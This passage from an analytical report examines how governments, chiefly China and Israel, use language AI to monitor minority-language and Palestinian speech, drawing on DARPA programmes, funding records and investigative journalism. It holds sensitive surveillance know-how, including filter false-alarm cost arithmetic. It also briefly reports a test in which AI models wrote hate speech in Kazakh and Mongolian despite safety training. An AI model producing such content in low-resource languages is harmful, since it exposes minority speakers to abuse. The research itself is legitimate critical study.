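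Search has since moved towards using the same multilingual language models that now handle translation. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of the field, covers systems that use these models to retrieve documents and write a response. With such a system, an analyst could ask a question and get an answer, with less need to assess a list of documents.

### Sorting by subject and naming people

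A state that could translate everything would still have too much to read. DARPA's page on its *LORELEI* programme makes this point about the agency's own analysts and says the programme aimed to extract topics, names, events, sentiment and relationships. Building software for a single language had taken years and tens of millions of dollars, mostly to translate or transcribe examples. DARPA wanted first results within 24 hours of an emergency.

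The agency listed disaster relief, peacekeeping and epidemics as uses. DARPA's *LORELEI Imagines Rapid Automated Language Toolkit* (2015) also mentions military operations and names public news and social media as the sources. LORELEI used 24 languages for development and held back seven more as surprise test languages: Ilocano, Kinyarwanda, Odia, Oromo, Sinhala, Tigrinya and Uyghur.

The first language was Uyghur, in 2016, and teams had a month to build systems that could find reports of needs and problems in Uyghur text. The test case was a 2014 earthquake in Xinjiang. *The ARIEL-CMU situation frame detection pipeline for LoReHLT16* (Littell, Tian and colleagues, 2017) describes eleven categories. Eight covered needs such as water, shelter and rescue, and the other three were terrorism or extreme violence, civil unrest or widespread crime, and regime change.

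Relief workers have good reason to ask about unrest, because it can make a road unsafe for an aid convoy. The three categories are therefore poor evidence of a hidden purpose, but a security service could use the same output to locate protests.

The system by Littell and colleagues was the best of five at identifying the type of need or problem, but its results were weak. At its best, 46% of the reports it produced had the right type, and it found 27% of those it should have found. When the place also had to be right, those figures were only about 12% and 11% after four weeks. Most of the translated sentences available for training came from the Qur'an and from software menus, which contain little about earthquakes. The team partly avoided this problem by translating its English keywords into Uyghur and leaving the messages untranslated, which shows that sorting messages does not always require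 a translation system.

Sorting texts by subject once required specialists to build a system from scratch. It now seems much easier, since the best general-purpose models did it well with Uyghur texts on CMiLBench. The comparison with the LORELEI systems is loose, because every text in CMiLBench's test had a subject to find, whereas the LORELEI systems had to pick out a few relevant reports from a mass of text.

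Linking a message to a person involves two separate problems. One is working out whom the message mentions. In LORELEI's later tests, systems had to match names in a text with entries in a database. The database took its places from a public gazetteer and its people largely from the CIA's list of world leaders, and annotators added people and organisations relevant to each emergency. Language AI helps with this matching because spellings vary and many people share a name.

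A state must also work out who sent the message. This depends mostly on phone records, account registration or informants, and a state that lacks these gains little from a better translator. A state that requires people to register phones and accounts under their real names may already know who the sender is.

### Reviewing and acting

A linguist used to find a passage, understand it and judge its importance in one reading. MATERIAL tested whether someone who didn't know the language could make that judgment. English-speaking workers recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site read the summaries and decided whether each document matched the query. They could remove false alarms, but they could also discard relevant documents when a summary was poor.

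*Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) notes that recordings can take longer to skim than text, and that speech translation was less accurate than text translation. Summaries and transcripts save some of this time, but a reviewer may trust an error in them that the recording would have exposed.

Language AI helps least when a state acts on what it finds. Software can block a post automatically, and China combines automatic filters with human censors. But questioning or arresting someone takes officers, and if they act on a mistranslation, they can harm the person they visit.

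### How false alarms determine the cost

A hypothetical example shows where the savings come from. Suppose people send 10 million messages a day in a language, 1,000 of which interest the state, and one reviewer can read 500 a day. Suppose also that a filter finds 80% of the messages of interest. Its false positive rate is the share of the other messages that it wrongly flags.

| | Messages to review per day | Reviewers | Share of reviewed messages that are of interest |
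|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% false positive rate | about 100,800 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% false positive rate | about 10,800 | 22 | 7.4% |

Even the worse filter reduces the staff needed by 99%, although more than 99% of the messages it flags are harmless. Each day it wrongly flags about 100,000 messages and correctly flags 800. When almost all messages are harmless, wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than there are real targets, which is known as the base-rate problem.

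The filter's recall hardly affects how many reviewers the state needs. If it found only 400 of the 1,000 messages, the state would still need 201 reviewers at the 1% rate. Cutting false alarms reduces the number of reviewers much more, so a state with few of them might accept a filter that misses many relevant messages. According to NIST's plan, the user of a MATERIAL system can adjust its cut-off to get fewer false alarms or fewer misses.

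MATERIAL's results suggest that a false positive rate of 1% or lower is realistic for a single well-defined search. But a state that ran 50 searches over the same messages would get false alarms from each, so it would need more reviewers than the table shows.

Filtering reduces the number of reviewers a state needs. Translation matters as much, because it lets the state assign staff who speak only the majority language. Without it, all 202 reviewers would have to know the monitored language, and the state might not find that many whom it trusted.

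Even a filter with a low error rate can often flag harmless speakers. If mistakes fell at random, someone who sent 30 harmless messages a day would have a 26% chance of triggering a flag on any given day at the 1% rate. At the 0.1% rate, the chance would be 3% a day but 59% over a month. Real mistakes are not random, and are likely to fall repeatedly on people whose messages the filter misclassifies because of their dialect, job or favourite subjects, such as a journalist who reports on protests.

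### Does monitoring need less accurate software than helpful services do?

These figures support the argument that monitoring can work with worse software than helpful services need, because the errors mostly harm people outside the agency that uses it. A patient who gets a garbled translation of a prescription notices the problem, or suffers from it, and may stop using the service, while someone whose message a filter wrongly flags may never find out. For the agency, a wrong flag takes up a few seconds of a reviewer's time, or almost no time if it deletes flagged posts without review.

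Results from Babel and MATERIAL fit this argument. Babel's systems searched transcripts that a doctor could not work from. In MATERIAL, *Subtitles to Segmentation* (2020) tested better ways of dividing transcripts into sentences before translating them. For Lithuanian, the change raised one system's search score by 0.125 but did not raise the BLEU score for translation. A search can succeed even when the translation gets only one important word in a sentence right.

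But some helpful services tolerate errors too. *Induced Inflection-Set Keyword Search in Speech* (2019) describes keyword search as a focus of Babel and as useful in humanitarian crises. Relief planners can use a map of where people are asking for water even if the software misreads many of the messages. Rescuers and police both search and count, and those tasks tolerate errors. Monitoring has an advantage mainly over services in which someone relies on the accuracy of a particular sentence, such as medical interpreting, legal advice or emergency instructions.

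The agencies also care about errors more than the argument implies, because analysts have limited time and a list of mostly irrelevant documents wastes it. For the last two languages of MATERIAL, NIST's plan raised the weight on false alarms at the summary stage from 40 to 600, to encourage summaries that would let reviewers reject more irrelevant documents. With that weight, wrongly keeping one irrelevant document in 1,000 lowers the score by 0.6 points, as much as missing 60% of the relevant ones.

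Search still depends on accuracy. In the Babel table, keyword scores generally fell as transcripts got worse, and Igbo missed the target. In the Lithuanian experiment, only one of three translation systems scored above zero on conversational speech, so the other two would have helped an analyst no more than a system that returned nothing. This seriously limits how much error a state can tolerate, since much of what it might want to follow is casual conversation. But speech recognition and translation have both improved greatly since 2020, and a fairly modest gain can make a useless system usable.

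Dialect is an obstacle even for simple keyword search. Harper's briefing lists five regional pronunciations of the same Pashto letters. One of these letters is pronounced roughly as "sh" around Kandahar and "kh" around Peshawar, which is why the language's name can be Pashto or Pakhto. A recogniser trained in one region will miss words in another. More recordings can fix this, but somebody has to make and transcribe them.

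Satire and coded speech are harder to monitor. A post that praises a president in a mocking tone may contain no suspicious word, so a filter that looks for hostile subjects may let it through while flagging a news report about a riot. Recognising the mockery requires knowledge of the event and the local style of humour, either in the system or from a human reviewer. Larger language models can probably detect some irony in well-supported languages, but tests of topic sorting and translation are weak evidence of how well they would do so in Tigrinya or Uyghur.

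A private nickname for the police gets past a filter only while outsiders do not know it. An informant can explain it in a minute, and the state can then search months of stored messages for it.

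## What has China built to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean?

The Chinese government is funding research on monitoring online speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and a state laboratory plans to build a platform that does this automatically. Chinese companies also advertise for human censors who read Tibetan and Uyghur. Developers have built working translation and speech software for these languages, some of it with state backing. But no public evidence confirms that the planned platform is running, or that police use language models to read minority-language messages.

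The evidence varies in strength. A laboratory's stated aims show what officials want, but many research projects never produce a working system. A tender or contract shows that an agency was willing to pay for something, though not that it worked or that anyone used it. The strongest evidence would be confirmation that a system is in operation, which is hard to get because Chinese police do not explain how they read people's messages.

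Much of what outsiders know comes from *The party's AI*, which Ryan and colleagues wrote for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank in Canberra. *The party's AI* was funded by the Human Rights Foundation and relies heavily on what Chinese institutions publish about themselves, so its account of official aims is fairly solid. But Ryan and colleagues describe their evidence on minority-language and satellite surveillance as "necessarily partial".

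### Why the state stepped in

Ryan and colleagues attribute the state's role to how little a company would earn from building a good language model for any of these minorities. By official figures, China has about 1.7 million ethnic Koreans, some 6 million each of Tibetans and Mongolians, and about 12 million Uyghurs, in a population of 1.4 billion. Not everyone in these groups speaks or reads their group's language. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all sell AI censorship tools to smaller firms, but the language models behind these tools are made for Chinese, so posts in minority languages can escape them.

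This explanation doesn't fit Korean well, because developers can train models on South Korean text whether or not ethnic Koreans in China are a worthwhile market. It may also be becoming outdated for Tibetan. Ryan and colleagues list DeepSeek among the models that handle minority languages poorly, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored highest on CMiLBench's Tibetan translation task. The gap is clearest for Mongolian, which most commercial models still handled badly in late 2025.

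Companies still hire people to read these languages. Ryan and colleagues collected 100 advertisements from 2025 for online censors and found that some asked for minority-language skills, including one for a reviewer who knew Tibetan and Uyghur. Most of the jobs were for new graduates, and the most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about US$420 to $840. Reviewers also had to help improve the company's software by reporting harmless posts that it flagged, banned posts that it missed, and new slang or coded references. A Tibetan-speaking censor could therefore produce examples for training a Tibetan filter.

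At these wages, money is not the main obstacle to monitoring a small language. Paying the 202 reviewers in the earlier hypothetical 6,000 yuan each would cost about US$170,000 a month, although people with rare language skills may earn more. China also has many citizens who read both Chinese and a minority language, while American agencies generally lacked such readers for the languages they studied. Language AI probably helps the Chinese state mainly by letting it monitor more messages and rely less on staff from communities it distrusts.

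### The platform planned at Minzu University

The most explicit plan comes from the National Key Laboratory of Ethnic Language Intelligent Analysis and Security Governance, which the Ministry of Education set up in 2023 at Minzu University of China in Beijing. The state funds national key laboratories and sets their priorities. This one develops language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them for public-opinion monitoring, the Chinese state's term for tracking online speech to warn officials and to steer or suppress that speech.

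Monitoring software is already common for Chinese. Eefung, a company in Changsha, sells one product that follows news sites, another that watches social networks and issues early warnings, and a third that helps analysts write reports for their superiors. The laboratory wants to add minority languages and analyse images, sound and video as well as text.

According to passages from its website translated by Ryan and colleagues, the software would collect online material from minority regions and group it by subject. It would then convert the text, pictures, emoticons and video in a post into numerical features and combine them, giving some more weight than others. This could help it interpret a post whose meaning depends on a picture, such as a neutral caption under a photograph of a protest. The system would pick out keywords, write summaries and mark the words, audio segments or parts of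 an image that express a feeling. It would also detect "sensitive information".

All this would feed a "public-opinion prevention and control platform", which the laboratory says it will "ultimately" build to combine monitoring, analysis, early warning and decision-making. It says monitoring is needed because people with "ulterior motives" spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity, which can escalate into serious incidents. This concern has some basis, since false rumours have led to violence in many countries. But the system could find accurate reports of police abuse as easily as false ones, and officials would decide which counted as threats to unity.

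The laboratory also has resources that such a platform would need. It says it has built large knowledge bases for more than ten minority languages, including Kazakh and Yi. It has formed a consortium with six regional universities in Xinjiang, Qinghai, Inner Mongolia and Guangxi to share language data. Its director has led dozens of language-processing projects, including a major state-funded one on analysing public opinion across Chinese and minority languages.

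Ryan and colleagues state in their key findings that China is developing minority-language sentiment analysis and "in some cases already testing" it. Their two case studies of Minzu University centres support the claim about development, but neither describes a test or gives an accuracy figure. Readers therefore can't tell how well the software would handle slang, dialect and irony in ordinary posts.

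### A second centre, and the CMiLBench connection

Another centre at the same university, the National Language Resource Monitoring and Research Center, has won state funding for similar work. Its projects include a system for gathering and monitoring public opinion among minorities, a method for detecting and tracking topics discussed in both Tibetan and Chinese, and techniques for doing much the same in Mongolian and Chinese. Tracking a topic across two languages means recognising that a Tibetan post and a Chinese post are about the same event. An official who reads only Chinese could then follow an argument as it moves between the two communities.

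Grants are somewhat stronger evidence than a statement on a website, because a funding body approved a specific project. They do not show that the project succeeded or that a police force adopted the result.

CMiLBench, a test of language models in Tibetan, Uyghur and Mongolian, lists the minority-languages branch of this centre as an affiliation for all six authors, and the university's Institute of National Security for two of them. The most detailed public comparison of models in these languages therefore comes from an institution that has funding to monitor their speakers. Colleagues on the monitoring projects could use the benchmark to choose a model.

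Li and colleagues describe their goal as narrowing the digital divide between languages, and they provide a public project page. Their affiliations do not show that they work on surveillance or designed CMiLBench for it. None of the 17 tasks requires a model to find dissent or measure public opinion. Still, the benchmark fits the definition of dual use well, because the scores that make it useful for monitoring would also give a teacher much of the information needed to choose a model for Uyghur schoolchildren.

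### Speakers outside China

Minzu University's key laboratory lists serving the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad, among its purposes. It uses the same description of its monitoring research for Chinese minority regions and Belt and Road countries. Many of the languages are also spoken outside China. According to Ryan and colleagues, Kazakh has almost 2 million speakers in China and 13 million in Kazakhstan, while more than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. Tibetan also has speakers in India and Nepal.

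Some cross-border projects offer ordinary services. In 2021 a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a Uyghur translation app for schools and universities in Xinjiang and neighbouring parts of Central Asia. In 2025 the border city of Khorgos got a DeepSeek government service platform that handles Uyghur, Kazakh, Russian and Chinese. Ryan and colleagues accept that translation for trade and cultural exchange is not malign in itself.

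The evidence cited for a turn towards monitoring consists mostly of statements by researchers. A 2022 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence called language barriers a major constraint on counterterrorism, "maintaining stability", and the analysis of intelligence and public opinion in China and neighbouring countries. The passage does not describe a working system. Zhang Huaping of the Beijing Institute of Technology said in 2021 that monitoring systems would in future provide "multi-language intelligence services", and the languages he listed included Uyghur, Tibetan, Hindi and Burmese. He had earlier developed public-opinion analysis and minority-language processing in support of the crackdown in Xinjiang.

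A third centre at Minzu University collects data on the languages and cultures of Belt and Road countries. Several of its researchers co-wrote a paper on a Tibetan-language AI system with an engineer from Hikvision, whose cameras are a large part of the surveillance system in Xinjiang. Joint authorship is weak evidence that Hikvision sells anything based on the research.

Purchasing records provide better evidence of monitoring abroad. The Washington Post reviewed bidding documents and contracts for more than 300 Chinese government projects from 2020 onwards, and found orders for software to collect data from Twitter, Facebook and other foreign platforms. According to a copy of the article on Turkistan Times, a Uyghur news site, one buyer was a cyber centre in Xinjiang that catalogues Uyghur-language content abroad. This is the closest thing to documented operation outside China's borders,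 but it doesn't show how much of the reading is automated, since people who know Uyghur could sort the collected posts by hand. Stars and Stripes' *China harvests masses of data on Western targets* (2022) reports that Twitter told the Post it banned the use of its data service for surveillance.

### What government bodies have bought

The largest recent study of surveillance purchasing is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), from the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a research group in Washington. It covers Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It concludes that police are the main buyers of surveillance equipment, that they are acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology, and that the projects rely largely on domestic distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. The executive summary describes high-resolution cameras, biometric data and predictive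 policing, but does not mention translation, speech recognition or text analysis.

The study draws on some 346,000 government records, nearly half of them from Inner Mongolia, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms and flagged any record that contained at least two, since a single term such as "big data" might appear in a tender for school computers. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that this search found 368 contracts in Xinjiang. These contracts make up about 0.3% of the Xinjiang records, and police were the listed buyer in 55 of them.

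These records are a poor guide to whether Chinese agencies buy language software as well as cameras. The Tibetan records end in June 2025 and those from Xinjiang in April 2025, so they miss more recent purchases of language models. In September 2025, for example, China Mobile's Tibet branch issued a tender to move a Tibetan language model to servers with Huawei chips, according to Ryan and colleagues. Even within the period covered, the C4ADS filter might miss a tender like this if its description contained too few surveillance terms. Introvigne reports that C4ADS also acknowledges that agencies may keep their most sensitive contracts off public websites.

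The China Mobile tender is good evidence that a Tibetan model existed and that a state-owned company meant to run it, but it does not show what the model was for. The company could use it to answer customers in Tibetan. However, *Digital Surveillance in Tibet* (Namgyal, 2026) describes the same China Mobile branch as central to the networks that carry police camera footage and connect monitoring platforms in Tibetan areas. If the police wanted to add language software to those platforms, China Mobile, one of their main suppliers, would already have a model to offer.

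Police can also monitor a minority without understanding its language. One term that C4ADS researchers used to find records, quoted by Tatlow and Feng, translates as "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Cameras, checkpoints and phone records can show where a Uyghur goes and whom she calls. Language software also shows what she says, but this adds less to surveillance where the police already know so much.

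### iFlytek

iFlytek, a Chinese company that specialises in speech recognition, is the likeliest commercial supplier of language software to police in these regions. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that police in Xinjiang had bought iFlytek systems for collecting voice samples, and in 2019 the United States put the company on its trade blacklist, citing repression in Xinjiang. A voice-sample system identifies who is speaking from the sound of the voice. It need not understand a word, so the purchase is evidence that police could recognise Uyghur speakers on the telephone, and not that they could automatically transcribe what those people said.

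More recent sources describe iFlytek's wider police work and its language products separately. Ryan and colleagues call the company a major provider of language-model systems to China's police, courts and prisons. It also has a tool that turns printed Uyghur into digital text, which Li and colleagues used to scan examination papers for CMiLBench. iFlytek could plainly combine its police work with its Uyghur technology, but this evidence doesn't prove that it has given police a system for transcribing Uyghur or Tibetan conversations.

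### DeepZang, SunshineGLM and the official case

China's public statements about minority-language AI mainly describe services. In 2019 and 2020, the state's translation bureau for minority languages developed speech recognition and speech translation for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh, Korean, Yi and Zhuang. An official said the software "built bridges for communication" between ethnic groups.

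DeepZang, a Tibetan language model from the company Choknor, now has the most publicity. *China's first Tibetan-language LLM DeepZang upgraded for applications including grassroots governance* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that it can converse, translate in real time and transcribe speech in Tibetan, Chinese and English. In October 2026 its developers met researchers and other companies in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to discuss an upgrade that would improve its simultaneous interpretation. The intended uses are public services, education, health care, tourism and "grassroots governance".

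Most of these uses would help people. A Tibetan herder who speaks little Chinese could describe a pain to a doctor, and a parent could read a notice from a school. The developers have also worked on offline use, which would matter on the plateau, where many places have poor reception. Offline use also helps protect privacy, because software that runs entirely on a phone doesn't have to send the conversation to a company's server.

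"Grassroots governance" is harder to assess because the phrase is broad and the newspaper gives no example. In Chinese official language it covers the running of villages and neighbourhoods, which can include handling benefit claims, settling disputes and keeping watch on residents. A village official could use the same interpreter to explain a pension form or to question somebody about a relative in India.

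DeepZang's developers reportedly trained it on nearly 70 million items of matched Tibetan and Chinese text and more than 30,500 hours of audio in three major dialects. If the items are sentences of reasonable quality, Tibetan has more translated text than most languages Meta classes as well supplied, although it is paired with Chinese rather than English. The audio runs to several hundred times the transcribed speech that Babel's teams had for each language. Having several dialects would address one of the main obstacles to recognising Tibetan speech, whether for speakers' own use or for surveillance. However, no independent test scores accompany the figures, and a large collection can contain many repeated or machine-made translations.

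Global Times calls DeepZang China's first Tibetan large language model, but the same claim has been made for SunshineGLM, a model from Tibet University in Lhasa. It is hard to tell which came first, because that depends on what counts as a language model and when it counts as launched. Tibetan Review's *China developing AI surveillance systems in minority languages* (2025) reports that China announced a Tibetan model in November 2025, which would become official once regulators had registered it. This was probably SunshineGLM. But the China Mobile tender shows that some Tibetan model already existed two months earlier, and Li and colleagues cite even older language models trained on text in minority languages, CINO from 2022 and MiLMo from 2023.

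These earlier models were much smaller and could not hold a conversation as DeepZang does, so the later developers can fairly claim to have built something new. The unqualified claim that either DeepZang or SunshineGLM was the first Tibetan language model is less convincing. Which model came first matters little for monitoring, because a small model that sorts texts by subject may be more useful to a censor than a larger one that chats.

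Local officials have justified this work in terms of both service and security. In June 2025 the Communist Party committee and city government of Lhasa announced a project to develop Tibetan language models and encourage their use, saying it would support the city's "high-quality development and long-term stability". In Tibet, "stability" often refers to preventing protest, although the term is broad in Chinese politics and appears in many documents unrelated to surveillance.

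### The Ethnic Unity Law

A new law gives officials and companies more reason to monitor minority languages. China's legislature adopted the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress on 12 March 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress* (Changhao Wei, 2026) compares the final text with drafts from September and December 2025. According to *Why China's ethnic unity law marks a shift towards assimilation* (Alcott Wei, 2026), the government says the law will build a sense of "national community", while the European Union and the United States have criticised it. Human Rights Watch's *China draft ethnic unity law tightens ideological control* (2025) warned that the first draft could help officials erase minority language rights and extend their control abroad.

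Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, examine what the law means for AI. Their essay appeared on 22 November in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Three articles matter most:

- Article 15 promotes the "digitalization" of minority languages.
- Article 31 creates a duty to delete and report prohibited content, and mentions AI by name. Turkistan Times describes this as an obligation on internet operators and technology companies to remove information that "undermines ethnic unity".
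- Article 52 tells local governments and other state bodies to strengthen early warning of "major risks and hazards" in ethnic affairs, and to improve their systems for alerts and reports.

Together, these articles can help with monitoring, although none of them orders anyone to build a language model to monitor Uyghurs. Article 15 could fund keyboards, dictionaries and better translation, which many supporters of small languages would welcome. But digitising a language also produces text and tools that a platform can use to find prohibited posts, and the resulting reports can supply the warnings that local officials must now provide.

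The law also requires schools to use Mandarin as the basic language of instruction, so the state is promoting software for minority languages while reducing their use in the classroom. If that policy works, fewer young people will write in Uyghur or Tibetan, and the state will have less need for software that reads those languages. Older people, religious teachers and relatives abroad would still use them, and these groups include many of the people the government distrusts most.

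Platforms already had a partly similar duty. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law prohibited content that incited ethnic hatred or discrimination, and rules in force since March 2020 required platforms to police posts that undermined ethnic unity, as Lopez and Ottinger point out. The new law gives that duty more weight. A platform with many Kazakh users must now delete prohibited posts in a language that its software may handle poorly. It can hire Kazakh speakers, buy a filter or block the language, as some platforms have done with minority languages.

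The law is also written to apply to people outside China, including foreigners, who undermine ethnic unity. Hood reports in *Fears Mount In Kazakhstan As Beijing's 'Ethnic Unity Law' Looms* that members of mostly Muslim Turkic minorities who were born in China and now live in Kazakhstan feel under pressure. Chinese police cannot simply arrest them there, but a record of their posts in Kazakh or Uyghur could still put relatives in Xinjiang at risk.

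### Could AI enforce the law?

The ChinaTalk essay distinguishes three ways AI might help enforce the law. It could police speech by finding and reporting prohibited posts. Before that, it must learn minority languages from data the state gathers. It could also produce material, either propaganda for the public or intelligence about people of interest. Propaganda is the hardest to do convincingly in a small language, because models generally write such languages worse than they read them.

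Oliver Lopez, an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh and the essay's lead author, examined the first use by asking AI models to write hate speech. They still complied in minority languages such as Kazakh and Mongolian. He concludes that AI is worse at policing these languages than people assume, and that the technology cannot yet fully meet the law's requirements. He also thinks the state has made progress in teaching AI minority languages, but that this progress is not reaching the commercial models people use.

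This was a small test by one author, and it measured safety training rather than a model's usefulness for surveillance. When a model refuses to write hate speech in Chinese but writes it in Kazakh, its safety training has failed to carry over. The model may still understand Kazakh quite well, since it has to understand the request to carry it out. A censor would ask a model to classify someone else's post as hateful or harmless, which needs no refusal. Developers could measure that ability by giving a model several hundred labelled posts in Kazakh and counting the hateful posts it found and the harmless ones it flagged.

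The result matters for companies that offer chatbots to the public in China, because the state holds them responsible for what their models write. It also matters for minority speakers, since a chatbot that insults Kazakhs in Kazakh exposes them to abuse the law is supposed to prevent. But it is weak evidence about a monitoring system built at a state laboratory, because the engineers would train that system on examples of the posts they wanted to find.

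Lopez and Ottinger also argue that only AI can do enough work to enforce so broad a law. This is plausible for reading every post, since few governments could hire enough people to do it. But China has also used large numbers of people to enforce its policies on minorities. In the "Become a Family" campaign, one of the terms Tatlow and Feng quote from the C4ADS research, officials have stayed in Uyghur homes, where they could hear and report what the family said. So the law can have severe effects even if no model ever reads Kazakh well.

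### Signs of systems in use

AsiaNews (2024) reports that authorities have detained Tibetans for exchanging simple messages on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and that many now avoid certain keywords and use coded terms. Turquoise Roof's *Weaponising Big Data*, an investigation of police databases in Tibet, describes systems that combine facial recognition with monitoring of internet browsing and apps. It reports that police have used one such database in a campaign that criminalises even moderate religious expression and advocacy for language rights.

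These reports are good evidence that a repressive system is operating, but much weaker evidence that it can interpret Tibetan. Police could find a message by searching a phone at a checkpoint, questioning a relative or looking for anyone who contacts people in India. They could also search messages for forbidden Tibetan words, which requires no AI. Tibetans who avoid particular words evidently fear such a search, whether or not one takes place.

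Outsiders know more about automatic censorship in Chinese because users can sometimes see it happen. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user sent the same phrase and got the same result.

Researchers could run a similar experiment in Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian and Korean, using accounts that put nobody in China at risk. If a platform blocked only messages containing certain words, a keyword list could explain the blocking. If it also blocked new paraphrases of the same idea while allowing harmless messages with similar words, that would be strong evidence that software was judging meaning. Covert surveillance would be harder to detect, because a system can read a message, report it to the police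 and still deliver it normally.

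## Which other governments have turned language AI on minorities, migrants or occupied populations?

Outside China, the best-documented cases are in Israel, Germany and India. The Israeli military uses language models to transcribe, translate and search the conversations of Palestinians in the West Bank, and has been training its own large model on intercepted Arabic. Germany's migration office uses software that estimates where asylum seekers come from based on their speech. The Indian state of Maharashtra wants a similar tool to find people who entered illegally from Bangladesh, but as of December 2026 it was still preparing to introduce it.

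### Israel's models for spoken Arabic

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's main electronic intelligence unit, has long intercepted Palestinian phone calls, helped by Israel's control of the telephone networks. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that the unit already had small language models that sort intercepted material by type, turn spoken Arabic into Hebrew text and search for keywords. Two sources said these models help the army find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. Another source described a model that looks for words suggesting "troublemaking" and said the army had used models to predict who might throw stones during raids.

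Officers in the West Bank who don't know Arabic can now read Hebrew translations of intercepted conversations without waiting for the unit's language centres. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these models, together with mass surveillance, had greatly increased the number of arrests. One said a commander sometimes simply wanted 100 arrests a month in his area. Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for renewable six-month terms, without charge or trial and on undisclosed evidence. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone. A mistranslated sentence could put somebody in prison for months without a court examining the translation.

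The larger model is meant to answer questions. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, told a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024 that the army had set up a team to adapt the technology behind ChatGPT after the chatbot appeared in late 2022. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it run the model on an internal, offline system. Sayedoff said existing models also handled only standard Arabic, so the army decided to train its own "on the dialects that hate us". The work sped up after October 2023, when language-model specialists from private companies joined the unit as reservists. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

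One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, about a thousand times the largest collections that the Linguistic Data Consortium made for DARPA's LORELEI programme. Phone calls alone may not account for all of this. Ten million transcribed calls would have to average 10,000 words each, or more than an hour of talk, so the unit must have either used far more calls or drawn heavily on other text. The Guardian's account, which appears in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, mentions text messages as well as calls. The Jerusalem Post says the model covers Lebanese dialects as well as Palestinian Arabic.

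Goshen said that an officer with such a model could ask whether two people had ever met and get an answer assembled from scattered records. He also warned that these models produce false answers. These are harder to catch than a bad search result, which someone can check by playing the recording it points to, because an answer drawn from hundreds of conversations may have no single source.

The evidence that the model exists is strong, since three security sources confirmed it and the project's apparent leader described it in public. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether it had entered service. The evidence on the smaller models comes from anonymous insiders, who described them as working tools. Their accounts are more direct evidence of automated reading than anything public about Uyghur or Tibetan in China, but nobody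 has published figures that separate the models' effect on arrests from the effect of the war. The army did not answer the reporters' specific questions, saying only that professionals oversee its use of technology through a "rigorous process" intended to ensure accuracy.

### Why software struggles with spoken Arabic

Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers and an enormous amount of written text, so as a whole it is not a low-resource language. But most of that text is in Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school and use in newspapers, books and speeches. At home they speak dialects that differ from the standard, and from each other, in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. A Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand one another. People write dialect in messages, but there is no agreed spelling, and few of those messages are public.

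A dialect can therefore be low-resource even when its language is not. *ArDia*, a collection of dialectal Arabic, had to draw much of its material from TikTok video captions. It contains over 900,000 examples labelled by dialect and describes itself as probably the largest collection of its kind.

*Saarland-Groningen at NADI 2025 Shared Task*, a paper from a competition on Arabic dialects, reports that OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper had a word error rate of 94% on dialectal speech before any adaptation, or nearly one mistake for every word spoken. Further training on dialect recordings supplied by the organisers reduced the rate to 40%. A transcript with that many errors is still unpleasant to read, but Babel's systems could find keywords in recordings that they transcribed even less accurately.

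These results support Sayedoff's complaint about existing models, at least for speech. An agency that intercepts calls does not lack data as the academics do, because it can train a model even on conversations with no intelligence value. One security source said that a call from somebody saying they were waiting outside a school would be of no interest to an analyst but "gold" for a model. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, objected that the army was taking personal information from people who were not suspected of anything and using it to train a tool that could later make them suspects.

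### Microsoft's cloud

Israel also used commercial services. An Associated Press (AP) investigation in February 2025, carried by Fortune (2025), found that the military used AI to search intercepted communications for suspicious speech and behaviour. Internal Microsoft data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to the AP report in the Manila Bulletin. The military could also use Microsoft's Azure cloud service to find passages where people gave each other directions, then compare these with its own systems to work out a location.

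According to the same report, Whisper sometimes invents text that nobody said, including violent remarks. This would be dangerous in an intercepted call, since a reader who knows only Hebrew could not tell an invented threat from a real one. But the data did not show which OpenAI models the military used, and the report did not trace any particular arrest or strike to such an error.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. On 6 August, the Guardian alleged more specifically that the military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre say the system lets officers play back the calls of many more ordinary civilians than before. Leaked files suggested that much of the data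 was held in the Netherlands and Ireland, and three sources from the unit said the system had helped prepare airstrikes. Storing calls doesn't require language AI, but transcribing them would let officers search what people said months before they came under suspicion.

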